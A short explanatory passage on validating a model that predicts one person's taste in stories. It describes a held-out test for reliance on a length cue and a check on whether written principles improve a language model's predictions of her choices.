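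The last 20 pairs test whether the model relies on a cue she doesn't use. After training, she looks for a simple feature that correlates with the model's scores, such as length. She then takes 20 pairs of new stories in which the model gives the longer one about an 85% chance of winning, and judges them without seeing its predictions. If those predictions are accurate, she should choose the longer story about 17 times. If she chooses it 13 times or fewer, which would happen only about 2% of the time with accurate predictions, the model is overrating long stories or something that goes with length.

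She can test written principles on the same 80 pairs, provided the principles come only from the training choices. A language model predicts her choices without the principles and then with them. If the principles don't improve its predictions, she shouldn't use them as a description of her taste, even if she agrees with every one.
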